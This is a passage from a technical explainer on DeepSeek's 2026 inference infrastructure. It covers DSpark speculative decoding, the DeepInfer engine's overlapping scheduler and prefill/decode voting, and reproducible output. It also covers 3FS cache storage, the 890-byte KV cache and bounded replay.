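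The time a check takes also depends on the model. Liu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *AdaSpark*, measured it on four small models. For a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, the time was nearly constant up to 8 tokens, but 10 tokens took 48% longer than 8. On a mixture-of-experts model, every additional token took more time because it could need different experts, and processing 16 tokens took more than twice as long as processing 2. (In a large service this matters less, since a full batch already uses most of the experts.)

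Checking also takes longer in long conversations. On Qwen3-4B, checking 16 tokens instead of 8 added 12 milliseconds after 443 tokens of text and 21 milliseconds after 8,444. DeepSeek's scheduler doesn't account for this effect. Cheng and colleagues argue that V4's attention keeps the effect small and that load balancing evens out the remaining differences between machines. This is plausible for V4 but may not hold for other models. LMSYS acknowledged that its time estimates might not fully account for text length either.

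AdaSpark instead learns the checking times and acceptance rates while it runs. It was more accurate than DSpark's confidence head at predicting which guesses would pass. On the three models without experts, it was at most 0.3% slower than checking the best fixed number of tokens, which the researchers had to find by testing. So for one user on one machine, the main benefit of adaptive checking is avoiding that testing. A public service gains more because its load changes constantly.

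DSpark still drafts a single sequence of tokens. Another approach keeps several possible continuations, such as "of course" and "no problem", and checks them together as a tree. Liu and Li (2026), who work on AI infrastructure at Baidu, did this with V4-Flash and an MTP-style drafter in *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*. They raised throughput by up to about 18.5% over drafting a single sequence, with the largest gains at small and medium batch sizes. V4's compressed cache makes the tree approach difficult because the engine has to keep a separate temporary record for each branch. Liu and Li regard their method as compatible with DSpark.

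### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released trained drafters for the preview versions of V4-Flash and V4-Pro. The checkpoints combine the drafters with the original model weights, which *DeepSeek's DSpark Gains Velocity* describes as unchanged. Anyone already running V4 could therefore add the drafter without retraining the model or testing its answers again. DeepSeek has since made DSpark part of its standard design. For V4.1-Flash, it dropped the multi-token module from the main training and trained a DSpark drafter afterwards, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

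DeepSeek also released DeepSpec, a repository of code for training and testing drafters, under the permissive MIT licence, according to AlphaSignal's *How DSpark Speeds Up LLM Inference by Deciding What Not to Verify*. DeepSpec includes Eagle3, DFlash and DSpark, and supports models from the Qwen3 and Gemma families. According to Wallstreetcn's *刚刚，DeepSeek V4更新DSpark，推理速度提升80%*, users first have the large model answer a set of prompts and store the results, then train a drafter on them, and finally test it on nine benchmarks.

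The default settings are for one machine with eight GPUs, which many universities and small companies could afford to rent. Storage is a bigger obstacle, because the saved results take up about 38 terabytes even for the small Qwen3-4B.

Developers soon used the release on models and hardware that DeepSeek hadn't covered. *Kimi-K3 DSpark* adapted DeepSpec's training recipe to Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It ran Kimi-K3 during training and used only about 150,000 samples because computing power was limited. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-DSpark*, Price built a version of vLLM for two to four workstation GPUs. With it, a single user received text about 1.15 to 1.25 times as fast as with the model's standard multi-token prediction.

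Price needed a custom version because no released engine supported DSpark yet, and DeepSeek's own engine was still private. SGLang's developers described a working version on 6 July, nine days after the release. vLLM's developers finished variable-length checking by mid-August, using a kernel that DeepSeek had added to DeepGEMM for drafts of different lengths.

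## What DeepInfer contains and how its scheduler works

DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the engine that DSpark runs in, on 20 October 2026. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务* (2026) reported the release at 17:19 Beijing time that day. In its 29 October technical reading of the code, 雷峰网 wrongly dated the release to "yesterday", more than a week late. DeepInfer uses the Apache 2.0 licence, as vLLM does. The licence lets anyone run the code, change it, sell services built on it and use any patents that contributors hold on their contributions.

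### One model, two kinds of chip, no server

DeepInfer runs only V4.1-Flash. By default it loads the version labelled 1017, which DeepSeek had released the weekend before, according to Riley. It needs either Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, such as the B200 and GB200 (labelled SM100 in Nvidia's software tools), or Huawei's Ascend 950. Operators with older chips can serve V4.1-Flash through vLLM, whose recipe for the model lists Nvidia's H100 and H200 and AMD's MI300X to MI355X, according to the forum summary *DeepInfer*.

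An engineer uses the released code by writing a short Python program that loads the model, passes it a list of prompts and collects the answers. This is enough for work where nobody is waiting for a reply, such as testing the model on 10,000 benchmark questions, summarising an archive or generating training data. The code has no server that accepts requests from users, so a company that wants to sell access to the model has to build one. The only network interface is a tool for measuring performance, which is off by default.

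### From kernels to structured output

DeepInfer's two main parts are a set of kernel libraries and an engine that uses them. DeepSeek had already published the libraries separately, and DeepInfer includes them as submodules, which are links to particular versions of other repositories. Someone who only wants faster matrix multiplication can still use DeepGEMM alone.

The engine's model code determines which kernels run, in what order and on which GPU. According to SGLang's *DeepSeek V4 1*, V4.1-Flash has 40 layers and 384 experts, and each token uses six of those experts plus a shared one. Its unusual structure, which DeepSeek (2026) calls a Causal Encoder–Decoder, uses half as many parameters for a prompt token as for an answer token. An engine written for V3 couldn't run the model without new code. DeepInfer divides the work among GPUs much as DeepSeek did in 2025, with each GPU computing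 attention for its own requests and the group sharing the experts.

The scheduler sits above the model code and decides which requests enter the next batch and where in memory their caches go. The model returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token, and with DSpark it also decides which guesses to accept.

Structured output makes the model's answer follow a fixed format. According to Wallstreetcn, the developer supplies either a JSON Schema, which describes the fields the data must have, or a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. Suppose a booking program needs a date in the form 2026-12-05. Once the model has written "2026-1", the month can only be 10, 11 or 12, so the engine sets the probability to zero for every token that doesn't start with 0, 1 or 2. The result is always a well-formed date,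 but it may be the wrong one.

### Preparing the next step early

In a simple engine, the CPU and the GPU take turns. The CPU chooses the requests and prepares a list of their cache locations. The GPU runs the model and samples the new tokens. The CPU then reads the tokens, adds them to the answers, checks which answers are finished and starts again.

Suppose the CPU's part of each step takes 4 milliseconds and the GPU's part takes 16. Each step then takes 20 milliseconds, and the GPU is idle for a fifth of the time. If better kernels cut the GPU's part to 8 milliseconds, the GPU is idle for a third of the time. This waiting therefore mattered more as DeepSeek's kernels became faster. Decode is affected most because its steps are short and a long answer needs hundreds or thousands of them.

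DeepInfer's remedy is what 雷峰网 calls the Zero-Overhead Batch Scheduler. The CPU works one step ahead of the GPU and catches up on older results in the meantime:

| The GPU computes | The CPU prepares | The CPU processes results from |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | Step 11 | Step 9 |
| Step 11 | Step 12 | Step 10 |
| Step 12 | Step 13 | Step 11 |

This works because a GPU takes its work from a queue. While the GPU computes step 10, the CPU can already queue parts of step 11. Markers in the queue, called events, signal when an operation has finished, so later operations that need its result can wait for it. For every outstanding step, the engine records which requests took part, what the scheduler decided and where the sampled tokens will appear, so the CPU can return to that step later without delaying the next one.

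With the times above, a step now takes 16 milliseconds instead of 20, which increases throughput on the same GPU by 25%. With the faster kernels, a step takes 8 milliseconds instead of 12, a 50% increase.

Overlapping CPU and GPU work is an older idea than DeepInfer. tom-jerr's *Evolution of SGLang Scheduler* describes how SGLang's scheduler also began by alternating between the two and overlapped them in later versions. DeepSeek has acknowledged taking ideas from SGLang. For outsiders, DeepInfer adds a production example of how to combine the overlap with drafts of changing length, which is difficult because the CPU has to plan each step before the result of the previous one is available.

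### A request with 1,000 cached tokens

Suppose a request has 1,000 tokens in its KV cache when step 10 begins. In that step, the GPU processes the newest token of the answer, which isn't in the cache yet, and three guesses from the drafter, computing keys and values for all four. The cache will then hold 1,001 valid tokens if every guess fails and 1,004 if all three pass.

The CPU has to prepare step 11 before it can determine which of these lengths is correct. It needs the length to reserve memory and to set how far back the attention kernel reads, and DeepInfer handles these two uses separately.

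When reserving memory, the CPU assumes the largest possible number of tokens. DeepInfer counts the tokens in flight, meaning those that the CPU has sent to the GPU but whose results it hasn't yet recorded. Here the count is 4, so the cache may already need room for 1,004 tokens. Step 11 could add another 4, so the CPU makes sure there is room for 1,008. With blocks of 64 tokens, the request's existing 16 blocks can hold 1,024, so it needs no more. If it had started with 1,018 tokens, the CPU would have reserved a seventeenth block in case the total reached 1,026. Occasionally the request won't need the extra block yet, but this wastes little memory and avoids the much worse problem of running out of space in the middle of a step.

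Attention needs the exact length, not an upper limit. Suppose two of the three guesses pass, so the correct length is 1,003. If step 11 used the old length of 1,000, the model would leave out the last three tokens of its answer. If it used 1,004, it would treat the rejected guess as part of the text. Either error would also give the next token the wrong position number, and V4.1-Flash uses these numbers to calculate how far apart two tokens are.

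The GPU therefore corrects the length itself. The result of step 10 is already in its memory, so it doesn't have to wait for the CPU to read the number and send it back. But requests can change rows when another request finishes or a new one joins the batch, so a request in row 7 of step 10 may be in row 5 of step 11. To help the GPU find the right result, the CPU supplies a map from each request's current row to its row in the previous step, with a special value for requests that have just arrived. At the start of step 11, a small kernel looks up row 7 in the results of step 10, finds that two guesses passed, and sets the length for row 5 to 1,003. When DSpark checks drafts of different lengths, the GPU updates the number of tokens to process in the same way.

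This arrangement also suits the prerecorded sequences of kernels that engines use during decode. A recording has a fixed capacity, so the engine records it for the largest case and keeps the actual lengths as data in the GPU's memory. The same recording then works for a request with 1,001 valid tokens or 1,004.

### Releasing memory late

Suppose a token accepted in step 10 ends the answer. The CPU detects this only while the GPU is computing step 11, which still includes the request. A simple engine could free the request's cache immediately, but here the GPU may still be using it. Step 11 will write keys and values for a few unnecessary tokens into the cache's blocks, and if the CPU had already reassigned those blocks to another user's request, the GPU could overwrite part of that user's conversation.

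DeepInfer instead puts the blocks in a waiting list and frees them at a fixed point in a later step. If the GPU is also copying some of the request's data, the engine waits for the event that marks the end of the copy. Each finished request therefore stays in memory slightly longer than necessary and takes up a place in one more step. For an answer that takes 125 steps, this adds less than 1% to the work, far less than the overlap saves.

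An engine that runs short of cache memory may also interrupt a request and resume it later. The GPU can then return results for a request that is no longer running. DeepInfer must not add these results to the request's token count as it normally would, or the count will be wrong when the request resumes.

The beginning and end of a run are also exceptions. The first step has no earlier results to process. After the last step, some results are still outstanding, and a final operation collects them so that no answer loses its last tokens.

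### When the overlap fails

The CPU's work adds no time to a step only if it fits within the time the GPU needs. If the GPU takes 8 milliseconds and the CPU takes 10, the step lasts 10 milliseconds and the GPU is idle for a fifth of it. That is much shorter than the 18 milliseconds the step would last if they took turns, but the overhead is not zero. 雷峰网 accordingly treats "zero overhead" as a goal.

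The risk is probably greatest with many short conversations on a fast chip. The CPU must update every request separately, so its work grows with the number of requests. The GPU spends much of a decode step reading weights, which takes the same time for 50 requests as for 200. Each new generation of chips shortens the GPU's part of the step, so engineers will have to keep speeding up the CPU's part too.

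### Voting on prefill or decode

With expert parallelism, a GPU's next step depends on what the other GPUs in its group are doing. They exchange tokens with one another in every layer, and all of them must take part in the same exchanges in the same order. If one began prefill while the others continued with decode, the exchanges wouldn't match.

This is a problem when one engine handles both stages, because new prompts arrive at different GPUs at different times. DeepInfer's GPUs therefore vote, under two rules:

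- Under the ALL rule, the group switches to prefill when every GPU has prompts to process. This wastes little, since no GPU has to sit through a prefill step with nothing to do.
- Under the ANY rule, one GPU with a waiting prompt is enough. This keeps a user from waiting a long time because the other GPUs happen to have no new prompts.

Each rule has its own minimum interval, which prevents the group from switching back and forth too often. Suppose five GPUs in a group of eight have new prompts. Under the ALL rule, the group keeps decoding, because switching would leave three GPUs idle and interrupt every answer in progress. If those three still have no prompts when the ANY rule's interval ends, the group switches anyway.

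A GPU may also vote for prefill but be unable to run it, because its cache memory is full or it has no free slot for another request. After the first vote, DeepInfer therefore has each GPU try to schedule its waiting prompts, and the group checks whether any GPU succeeded. If none did, the group returns to decode. If some did, the rest run an empty prefill step, in which they take part in the exchanges without any prompts of their own. CPUs can handle much of this coordination over a separate connection, so the votes needn't interrupt the GPUs' computation.

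DeepSeek's own service runs prefill and decode on separate machines, so its GPU groups rarely need to vote. The vote matters more to outsiders who run the released engine on a single group of GPUs, where it minimizes the interruptions that separate machines would avoid.

### Getting the same answer twice

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because the sampler picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Setting a value called temperature to 0 makes the sampler always take the most probable token, but the answers can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happened with companies' APIs and with vLLM or SGLang on a developer's own machine.

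One cause is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

Kernels split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel, and the fastest way to split them depends on the batch size. The scores for a prompt can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. This usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

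DeepInfer has two features that keep outputs identical from one run to the next. Deterministic output ensures that the same batch of prompts gives exactly the same results each time, and batch-invariant output ensures that a prompt gives the same results whatever else is in the batch. A public service needs batch invariance for reproducible answers, because it almost never processes the same batch twice. This usually makes the engine somewhat slower, since it can't always use the fastest kernel for the current batch size. Riley reports that both features work only on Nvidia's chips.

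Reproducible output has several uses:

- An engineer who is looking for the cause of a bad answer can produce it again.
- After changing a kernel, a developer can compare the new output with the old one token by token. Any difference must come from the change.
- Researchers can repeat one another's tests. Since DeepInfer is so far an engine for fixed batches of prompts, testing models is one of the most likely uses for it.
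- In reinforcement learning, an engine generates answers and separate training code then computes how probable each token was. If the two round differently, the training relies on slightly wrong probabilities.

Batch invariance also fixes a small inconsistency in speculative decoding. In theory, DSpark's acceptance rule leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged. Without batch invariance, however, rounding depends on the batch size, which changes when the model checks five guesses instead of two. The number of guesses depends on how busy the machine is, so the same prompt could get different answers at temperature 0 under different loads.

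### deepseek-recipe

On the same day, DeepSeek published deepseek-recipe, which converts structured requests from developers' programs into tokens for the model and converts the model's output back into structured data. Each request contains a list of messages, each with a sender, and sometimes a list of tools the model may use. deepseek-recipe turns the request into a single sequence of tokens, using special tokens to mark where a message begins, who wrote it and where a tool's result starts.

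Every engine that serves the model needs such a converter, and small mistakes in it are easy to overlook. If an outside provider's version leaves out a line break that was present in training, the model still answers, but perhaps a little worse. If it misreads the token that opens a tool call, a coding assistant may show the user the command instead of running it. Customers are likely to blame the model for either error. Global Times reports that the component follows exactly the same rules as DeepSeek's official API, so that services run by other companies behave the same way.

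According to Wallstreetcn, it supports OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses request formats and Anthropic's Messages format. Much existing software uses one of these formats, so a company can connect a program written for another provider's models to V4.1-Flash with few changes. This also makes it easier for DeepSeek's customers to switch to a cheaper provider of the same model.

The component also has to be fast, because programs now send very long prompts. If one CPU core converts a million tokens a second, the 98,400-token coding request described earlier would take about 98 milliseconds, about a quarter of the roughly 0.4-second average wait for the first token given in DeepSeek's deployment report. deepseek-recipe shortens the conversion by finding the special tokens first, so that different cores can convert the text between them. Ordinary text never merges with a special token,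 so the joined result is the same as if one core had converted everything. With eight cores and evenly divided text, the conversion would take about 12 milliseconds.

Output arrives a few tokens at a time, and users expect to see it immediately, so the converter interprets the answer as it grows. It sometimes has to wait for the next token before it can pass anything on, because a tool's name may be spread over several tokens and a single Chinese character can be split between two.

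### What DeepSeek held back

Besides the server that accepts requests, the release lacks three parts of the online service:

- KV cache management, which decides which conversations' caches to keep, where to store them and when to delete them.
- Load balancing between replicas, the separate copies of the model that share the traffic. When a request arrives, this code picks a copy. The best choice depends on how busy each copy is and on where the conversation's cache is.
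- The parts that connect separate machines for the different stages. There are three stages, because V4.1-Flash also accepts images and DeepSeek can run the network that processes them, the vision encoder, apart from prefill and decode.

DeepSeek withheld the first two because their code is too closely tied to its internal infrastructure. According to the forum summary *DeepInfer*, the company says it has not released them completely "yet", which leaves open whether it will. For the third, DeepSeek noted that the engine already has most of the necessary functions, so an operator mainly has to write the code that joins them.

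The missing pieces exist for other engines. vLLM (2026) supports separate prefill and decode machines and has integrated Mooncake Store, a cache pool that several copies of the engine can share. For V4.1-Flash, SGLang can keep caches either in the host machine's memory or in a Mooncake store. An outsider who wants a complete service can start with vLLM or SGLang and copy ideas from DeepInfer, or start with DeepInfer and write code to connect it to a cache store. The first option is less work because vLLM and SGLang also include a server. The second keeps DeepSeek's tuned engine, but each new version of DeepInfer may require changes to the connecting code.

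### The 2026 production layout

DeepSeek said it runs prefill on ordinary 8-GPU servers and decode on groups of 64 to 128 GPUs, according to Wallstreetcn. Chinese companies call these larger groups supernodes, and a fast internal network links the chips in each one. In 2025, DeepSeek had to build each 144-GPU decode unit from 18 servers connected by slow links.

Decode needs the larger groups, as in the 2025 design, so that each expert gets a big enough batch. With 100 requests per GPU, each of V4.1-Flash's experts would receive about 12.5 tokens per step in a group of 8 GPUs and 200 in a group of 128.

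In prefill, even two GPUs have enough tokens to keep the experts busy, so memory determines the minimum number of GPUs. At four bits per parameter, 552 billion parameters take up about 276 gigabytes, more than a single B200 can hold. This fits DeepSeek's practice of spreading the experts over 2 to 8 GPUs during this stage.

DeepSeek also automatically adjusts the ratio of prefill to decode GPUs. Suppose that one morning, 80 GPUs are just enough for prefill and 320 are just enough for decode. In the afternoon, users send documents twice as long but want equally short answers, and most of the text isn't in the cache. Prefill now needs at least 160 GPUs, while decode needs only slightly more than before. With a fixed ratio, users would wait longer and longer for their first token while many decode GPUs had spare capacity. Automatic scaling adds prefill machines when prefill demand rises and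 removes them when it falls.

According to Riley, the smallest deployment that DeepSeek describes as efficient has 128 GPUs, 64 for prefill and 64 for decode. One prefill unit and one decode unit in the 2025 design used 176 in total. Even 128 is far beyond the reach of most companies. A single server with 8 Blackwell GPUs has enough memory for the model, but each token would cost much more because each expert would process such small batches.

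### "Fully open-sourced"

In its announcement, DeepSeek referred to "fully open-sourced models, operator libraries, and inference frameworks", which is a fair description of the published code. The licence permits commercial use, the engine is the one DeepSeek runs in production, and the code includes difficult parts such as the scheduler. DeepSeek also listed the omissions in the repository.

That description of the framework is wrong by DeepSeek's own definition. According to Global Times, DeepSeek described the framework's task in the same announcement as "orchestrating and scheduling vast compute clusters". The released scheduler coordinates one group of GPUs. DeepSeek held back the parts that orchestrate a cluster, which choose between copies of the model, move requests from prefill to decode machines and share caches across the cluster. "Open-source engine" would have been accurate.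 凤凰网科技 nevertheless reported that DeepSeek had "comprehensively" open-sourced its internal framework, and neither its article nor the one in Global Times mentioned that anything was missing.

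## 3FS and the reuse of earlier computation

DeepSeek withheld the code that manages stored KV caches, but it had already published 3FS, the file system that holds them, in February 2025. Stored caches have since become much more important to the cost of its service. The cache already held 56.3% of input tokens in February 2025 and 97.2% on DeepSeek's Huawei machines in 2026, so the share the chips must compute has fallen from 43.7% to 2.8%.

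### What a cache hit saves

The main reason is probably the growth of agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps. At each step the model issues a command, such as one to run a test, and the program sends back the result along with everything that came before.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each later request adds 500. By the 100th request the conversation is 59,500 tokens long, but the program has sent 3,475,000 tokens in total, because each request resends the whole conversation so far. Without a cache, the model has to process all of them. A cache lets it process each token only once, for a total of 59,500, which is about 58 times fewer.

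For *DualPath*, a paper from Peking University, Tsinghua University and DeepSeek, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded coding tasks from DeepSeek's agent training. The tasks averaged 157 turns. The average request contained 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new, so the cache could supply the other 98.7%.

Earlier computation can be reused only for the opening stretch of text that is identical to an earlier text, because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. An agent program that puts the current time in its first line can therefore reuse almost nothing.

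Reading a stored cache also takes time, but much less than computing it again. V3's cache for the 98,400-token coding request takes up 6.9 gigabytes, which one machine can read from 3FS in about 0.16 seconds. Each of DeepSeek's eight-GPU V3 servers processed about 32,200 uncached tokens a second, so computing the cache again would occupy one server for about three seconds.

### A file system built for training

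DeepSeek developed 3FS, short for Fire-Flyer File System, before it had a large public service. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), its paper on the cluster it used for training, describes 180 storage servers. Each server has 16 solid-state drives (SSDs) of 15.36 terabytes and two network cards that each carry 25 gigabytes a second. Together the drives hold 44 petabytes, or 22 petabytes of data if two copies are kept. The servers supported a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware.

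*Fire-Flyer File System (3FS)* (Yang and Li, 2025) lists four uses for the system: preparing training data, feeding it to the GPUs, saving a model's state during training, and storing KV caches. All four involve moving large amounts of data between many machines at once.

3FS makes the drives in all the servers look like one large disk. It splits each file into chunks and spreads them over many drives, so a program reading a large file reads from many drives at once. Every machine can reach every storage server over the network and receives data directly into its memory by RDMA. A separate database records which chunks make up each file.

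Each chunk has copies on several drives, which form a chain. 3FS keeps the copies consistent with a method called CRAQ (chain replication with apportioned queries). Suppose servers A, B and C hold copies of one chunk, and a program replaces version 1 with version 2:

1. The program sends the new data to A, which passes it on to B, which passes it on to C.
2. When C, the last in the chain, has stored version 2, that version becomes final, and a confirmation travels back through B to A.
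3. Until the confirmation arrives, A and B keep both versions. If another program reads the chunk from B in the meantime, B asks C which version is final.
4. B then returns that version from its own drive. As flaneur2020 (2026) explains, only the version number has to travel from C, so the extra question costs little.

A program can therefore read from any copy and never gets outdated data. Writing is slower, because the data has to reach every copy. This trade-off suits KV caches well, because an engine writes each entry once and never changes it, but may read it at every later step of a task.

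Many fast drives can also send data faster than a single machine can receive it. If a machine requests data from 100 servers and they all reply at once, the replies congest its network connection. In 3FS, a server first reads the data from its drive and then sends the machine a request to transfer it. The machine allows only a limited number of transfers at a time, which delays each read slightly but keeps the total speed high.

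In the 2024 paper, DeepSeek reported that 3FS read 8 terabytes a second, out of the 9 that the network cards could carry. When DeepSeek released 3FS on 28 February 2025, it reported 6.6 TiB (7.3 terabytes) a second for 180 servers. Tom's Hardware notes that training jobs were reading another 1.4 terabytes a second during that test, so the network was again nearly full. A single machine looking up KV caches could read more than 40 GiB a second. In a sorting test on 25 storage servers, 3FS handled 3.66 TiB a minute.

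*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* credits caching on disk with reducing the cost of serving language models by an order of magnitude. That is plausible for an agent whose requests are almost entirely cached. But in February 2025 the hit rate was 56.3%, so caching cut the number of tokens that needed prefill by little more than half.

### When reading becomes the bottleneck

With agents, the GPUs have so little left to compute that they can be left waiting for the stored caches. Wu and colleagues calculated that V3.2 has to load about 22 gigabytes of cache for every quadrillion operations on an average agent request. In their servers, eight GPUs shared one storage connection of 50 gigabytes a second, so loading took about 0.44 seconds. At DeepGEMM's best speed, eight H800s could do the operations in less than 0.1 seconds. Newer hardware makes the imbalance worse, because data transfer speed relative to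 computing speed fell by a factor of 14.4 from Nvidia's Ampere generation to Blackwell.

Usually, only prefill machines read stored caches, so their storage connections are full while those of the decode machines are almost idle. DualPath lets decode machines read some of the caches and pass them to the prefill machines over the faster network that the GPUs use to exchange tokens. It gives those exchanges priority and sends the caches in the gaps between them.

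The team tested this with V3.2 on two prefill servers and four decode servers, with 3FS as the store. On fixed batches of agent tasks, DualPath was up to 1.87 times as fast as DeepSeek's unmodified engine. It was about as fast as a version that skipped all cache transfers, which is strong evidence that the storage connections had been the main bottleneck. In a simulated live service, the same servers could accept 2.25 times as many new agents per second with DualPath without exceeding the limits on waiting time.

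### From 70 kilobytes to 890 bytes

DualPath makes better use of the connections, but a smaller cache reduces the data that must be read, stored and held in GPU memory. V3 used multi-head latent attention to shrink its cache to 70 kilobytes per token. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek reduced the part of the cache that covers the whole text, which it calls global KV, to 890 bytes per token. As in V4, each layer also keeps full entries for the 128 most recent tokens, and this local cache doesn't grow with the length of the text.

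Most of the reduction comes from sharing between layers. In V3, each of the 61 layers stores its own entries. In V4.1-Flash, only 4 of the 40 layers create global entries, and most of the others reuse them:

| Layers | Layers that create global entries | Tokens per entry | Entries stored per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (local attention only) | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3–20 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 21–40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
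| Total | 4 | | 2.5 |

A layer that reuses entries still computes its own queries, so it can take different information from the same entries. To save computation, a layer reads only the 512 global entries that seem most relevant to the current token. Four of the layers that share entries make their own selection, and the other 30 also reuse an earlier layer's selection.

DeepSeek also stores each number in 4 bits instead of 8. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so every group of 16 numbers gets its own 8-bit scaling factor, much like the factors that DeepGEMM uses for 8-bit multiplication. An entry has 512 numbers, which take up 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes for the scaling factors. A smaller key, which the model uses to select relevant entries, adds 68 bytes. The published size follows from these figures:

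2.5 entries × (256 + 32 + 68) bytes = 890 bytes

If every layer from the third onwards stored its own entries, the cache would need about 10,300 bytes per token. Sharing entries between layers makes the cache more than 11 times smaller, and 4-bit storage nearly halves what is left.

A million-token text needs 0.89 gigabytes. With V3's design, it would need 70 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an H800.

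It is unclear how much this compression reduces quality. DeepSeek uses the 4-bit format only for storage, and it imitated the format's rounding errors in the last part of training so that the model could adapt. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls the loss marginal. On LongBench-V2, a test of long texts, the base version of the model scored 45.2, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. The new model did no worse than V4-Flash even though its cache is a quarter of the size, but it is also larger and has newer training data, which could hide a loss from compression.

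### Why DeepSeek stopped storing the local cache

The local cache takes up little GPU memory but a surprising amount of long-term storage. To continue a conversation from a given point, the engine needs every layer's local entries for the preceding 128 tokens. If each entry has 512 one-byte numbers, a snapshot of these entries for the first 20 layers of V4.1-Flash takes up about 1.3 megabytes. The average agent turn in Wu and colleagues' data adds 605 tokens, including the model's output, and the global entries for those tokens take up only 0.5 megabytes.

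DeepSeek considered several solutions for V4, according to *DeepSeek V4*. Storing the local entries of every token avoids all recomputation, but the drives write huge amounts of data that is never read, since a later request needs only the entries for the last 128 tokens. If the engine stores no local entries, it saves the space but has to rebuild them after every hit. DeepSeek chose to save a snapshot at the end of each prompt and another at the end of each answer. Even so, local entries filled nearly half of the store.

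Most of these snapshots soon became useless. Global entries are worth keeping for a long time because people may return to a conversation days later, but a local snapshot matters only until the next turn, which comes within minutes for an active agent. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek therefore moved local caches from long-term storage to 10% of each machine's ordinary memory, where it keeps them for only a few minutes. This nearly halves the amount of stored data, and smaller global entries cut the rest to a quarter of its previous size, so the store needs about an eighth of the space it needed for V4-Flash.

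### Replaying 128 tokens instead of 2,560

Sometimes a user returns after the local cache has gone, and the engine must rebuild it. Exact recovery is expensive because every layer depends on the one below. An entry in layer 20 depends on the last 128 tokens in layer 19. The oldest of those depends on the 128 tokens before it in layer 18, and so on down. For 20 layers, the engine has to process the last

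20 layers × 128 tokens = 2,560 tokens

again. SWA Bounded Replay (SWA stands for sliding-window attention) processes only the last 128 and ignores local connections to anything earlier. If the replay starts at position *s* and the window has *W* tokens, the token at position *i* looks back to

max(*s*, *i* − *W* + 1)

Suppose the store has the global entries for 10,000 tokens of a conversation, and the user adds 400. The engine replays tokens 9,873 to 10,000 together with the 400 new ones, so it processes 528 tokens instead of 2,960. In a normal pass, token 9,873 would look back as far as token 9,746. In the replay it has no local neighbours before it, so its entries are somewhat wrong. Token 10,000 looks back over all 128 tokens, as usual, but their entries are approximate. The replayed tokens can still use the stored global entries for the earlier text, which the engine doesn't overwrite.

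DeepSeek bases the shortcut on earlier research, which found that information travels much less far through such layers in practice than it could in theory. There is little direct evidence of how the shortcut affects quality. In the section of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* on the method, DeepSeek says that it "barely compromises response quality" but gives no scores with and without it. In the conclusion, DeepSeek warns that the approximation may still harm the model's abilities in untested cases, and plans more tests of conversations that resume from the cache.

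The approximation makes the results for new text depend slightly on where the cached part ended, so the same conversation can get different answers even if the kernels are batch-invariant. It also introduces error into the new global entries, which later turns will use if the engine saves them. Testing whether these errors accumulate over dozens of interrupted turns is therefore more important than testing the quality of one answer.

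### Half the layers for most of the prompt

DeepSeek uses the same replay for a larger saving in prefill. V4.1-Flash has 20 encoder layers followed by 20 decoder layers. In an ordinary model, each layer calculates its keys and values from its own input, so every prompt token has to pass through all 40. In V4.1-Flash, the global entries for the decoder come straight from the output of layer 20:

entry for decoder layer *l* = *H*<sub>20</sub> × *W*<sub>*l*</sub>

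Here *H*<sub>20</sub> is the list of numbers that represents the token after layer 20, and *W*<sub>*l*</sub> is a table of learned weights for layer *l*. Once a prompt token has passed through the encoder, the engine can calculate the decoder's global entries for that token without running the decoder. The idea comes from YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper half of a model uses a cache that the lower half produces.

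The exception is the decoder's local entries, which each decoder layer calculates from its own input. The model needs them to write the first tokens of its answer. Calculating them exactly would again require running the last 2,560 tokens of the prompt, this time through the decoder, but bounded replay runs only the last 128.

The table shows how much this matters when the encoder's local cache is available. One unit of work is one token processed in one layer.

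| New tokens in the prompt | All 40 layers | Encoder–decoder with exact replay | Encoder–decoder with 128-token replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 429 | 17,160 | At least 59,780 | 11,140 |
| 2,800 | 112,000 | 107,200 | 58,560 |
| 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,051,200 | 1,002,560 |

For a long new document, the encoder–decoder design halves the work with either kind of replay. An average request on the Huawei machines has 2,800 new tokens. At that length, exact replay would cancel nearly all of the saving, while the short, approximate replay cuts the chips' work by 48%. For a typical agent step of 429 tokens, exact replay would more than triple the work, so the design would have been a poor choice for agents without the approximation.

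The decoder replay is also riskier than the encoder replay, because the engine uses it for every prompt, not only when a local cache has expired. DeepSeek therefore simulated the replay during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with the approximate entries.

### The store in October 2026

*DeepInfer* gives the capacity of DeepSeek's current store on 3FS as about 100 PiB, or 113 petabytes. In deployment notes published with DeepInfer, DeepSeek says that it keeps caches from agents for three days and caches from chats for seven, and that reads peak at 10 TiB a second. DeepSeek probably keeps agents' caches for less time because agents produce far more text than people do and rarely resume old tasks.

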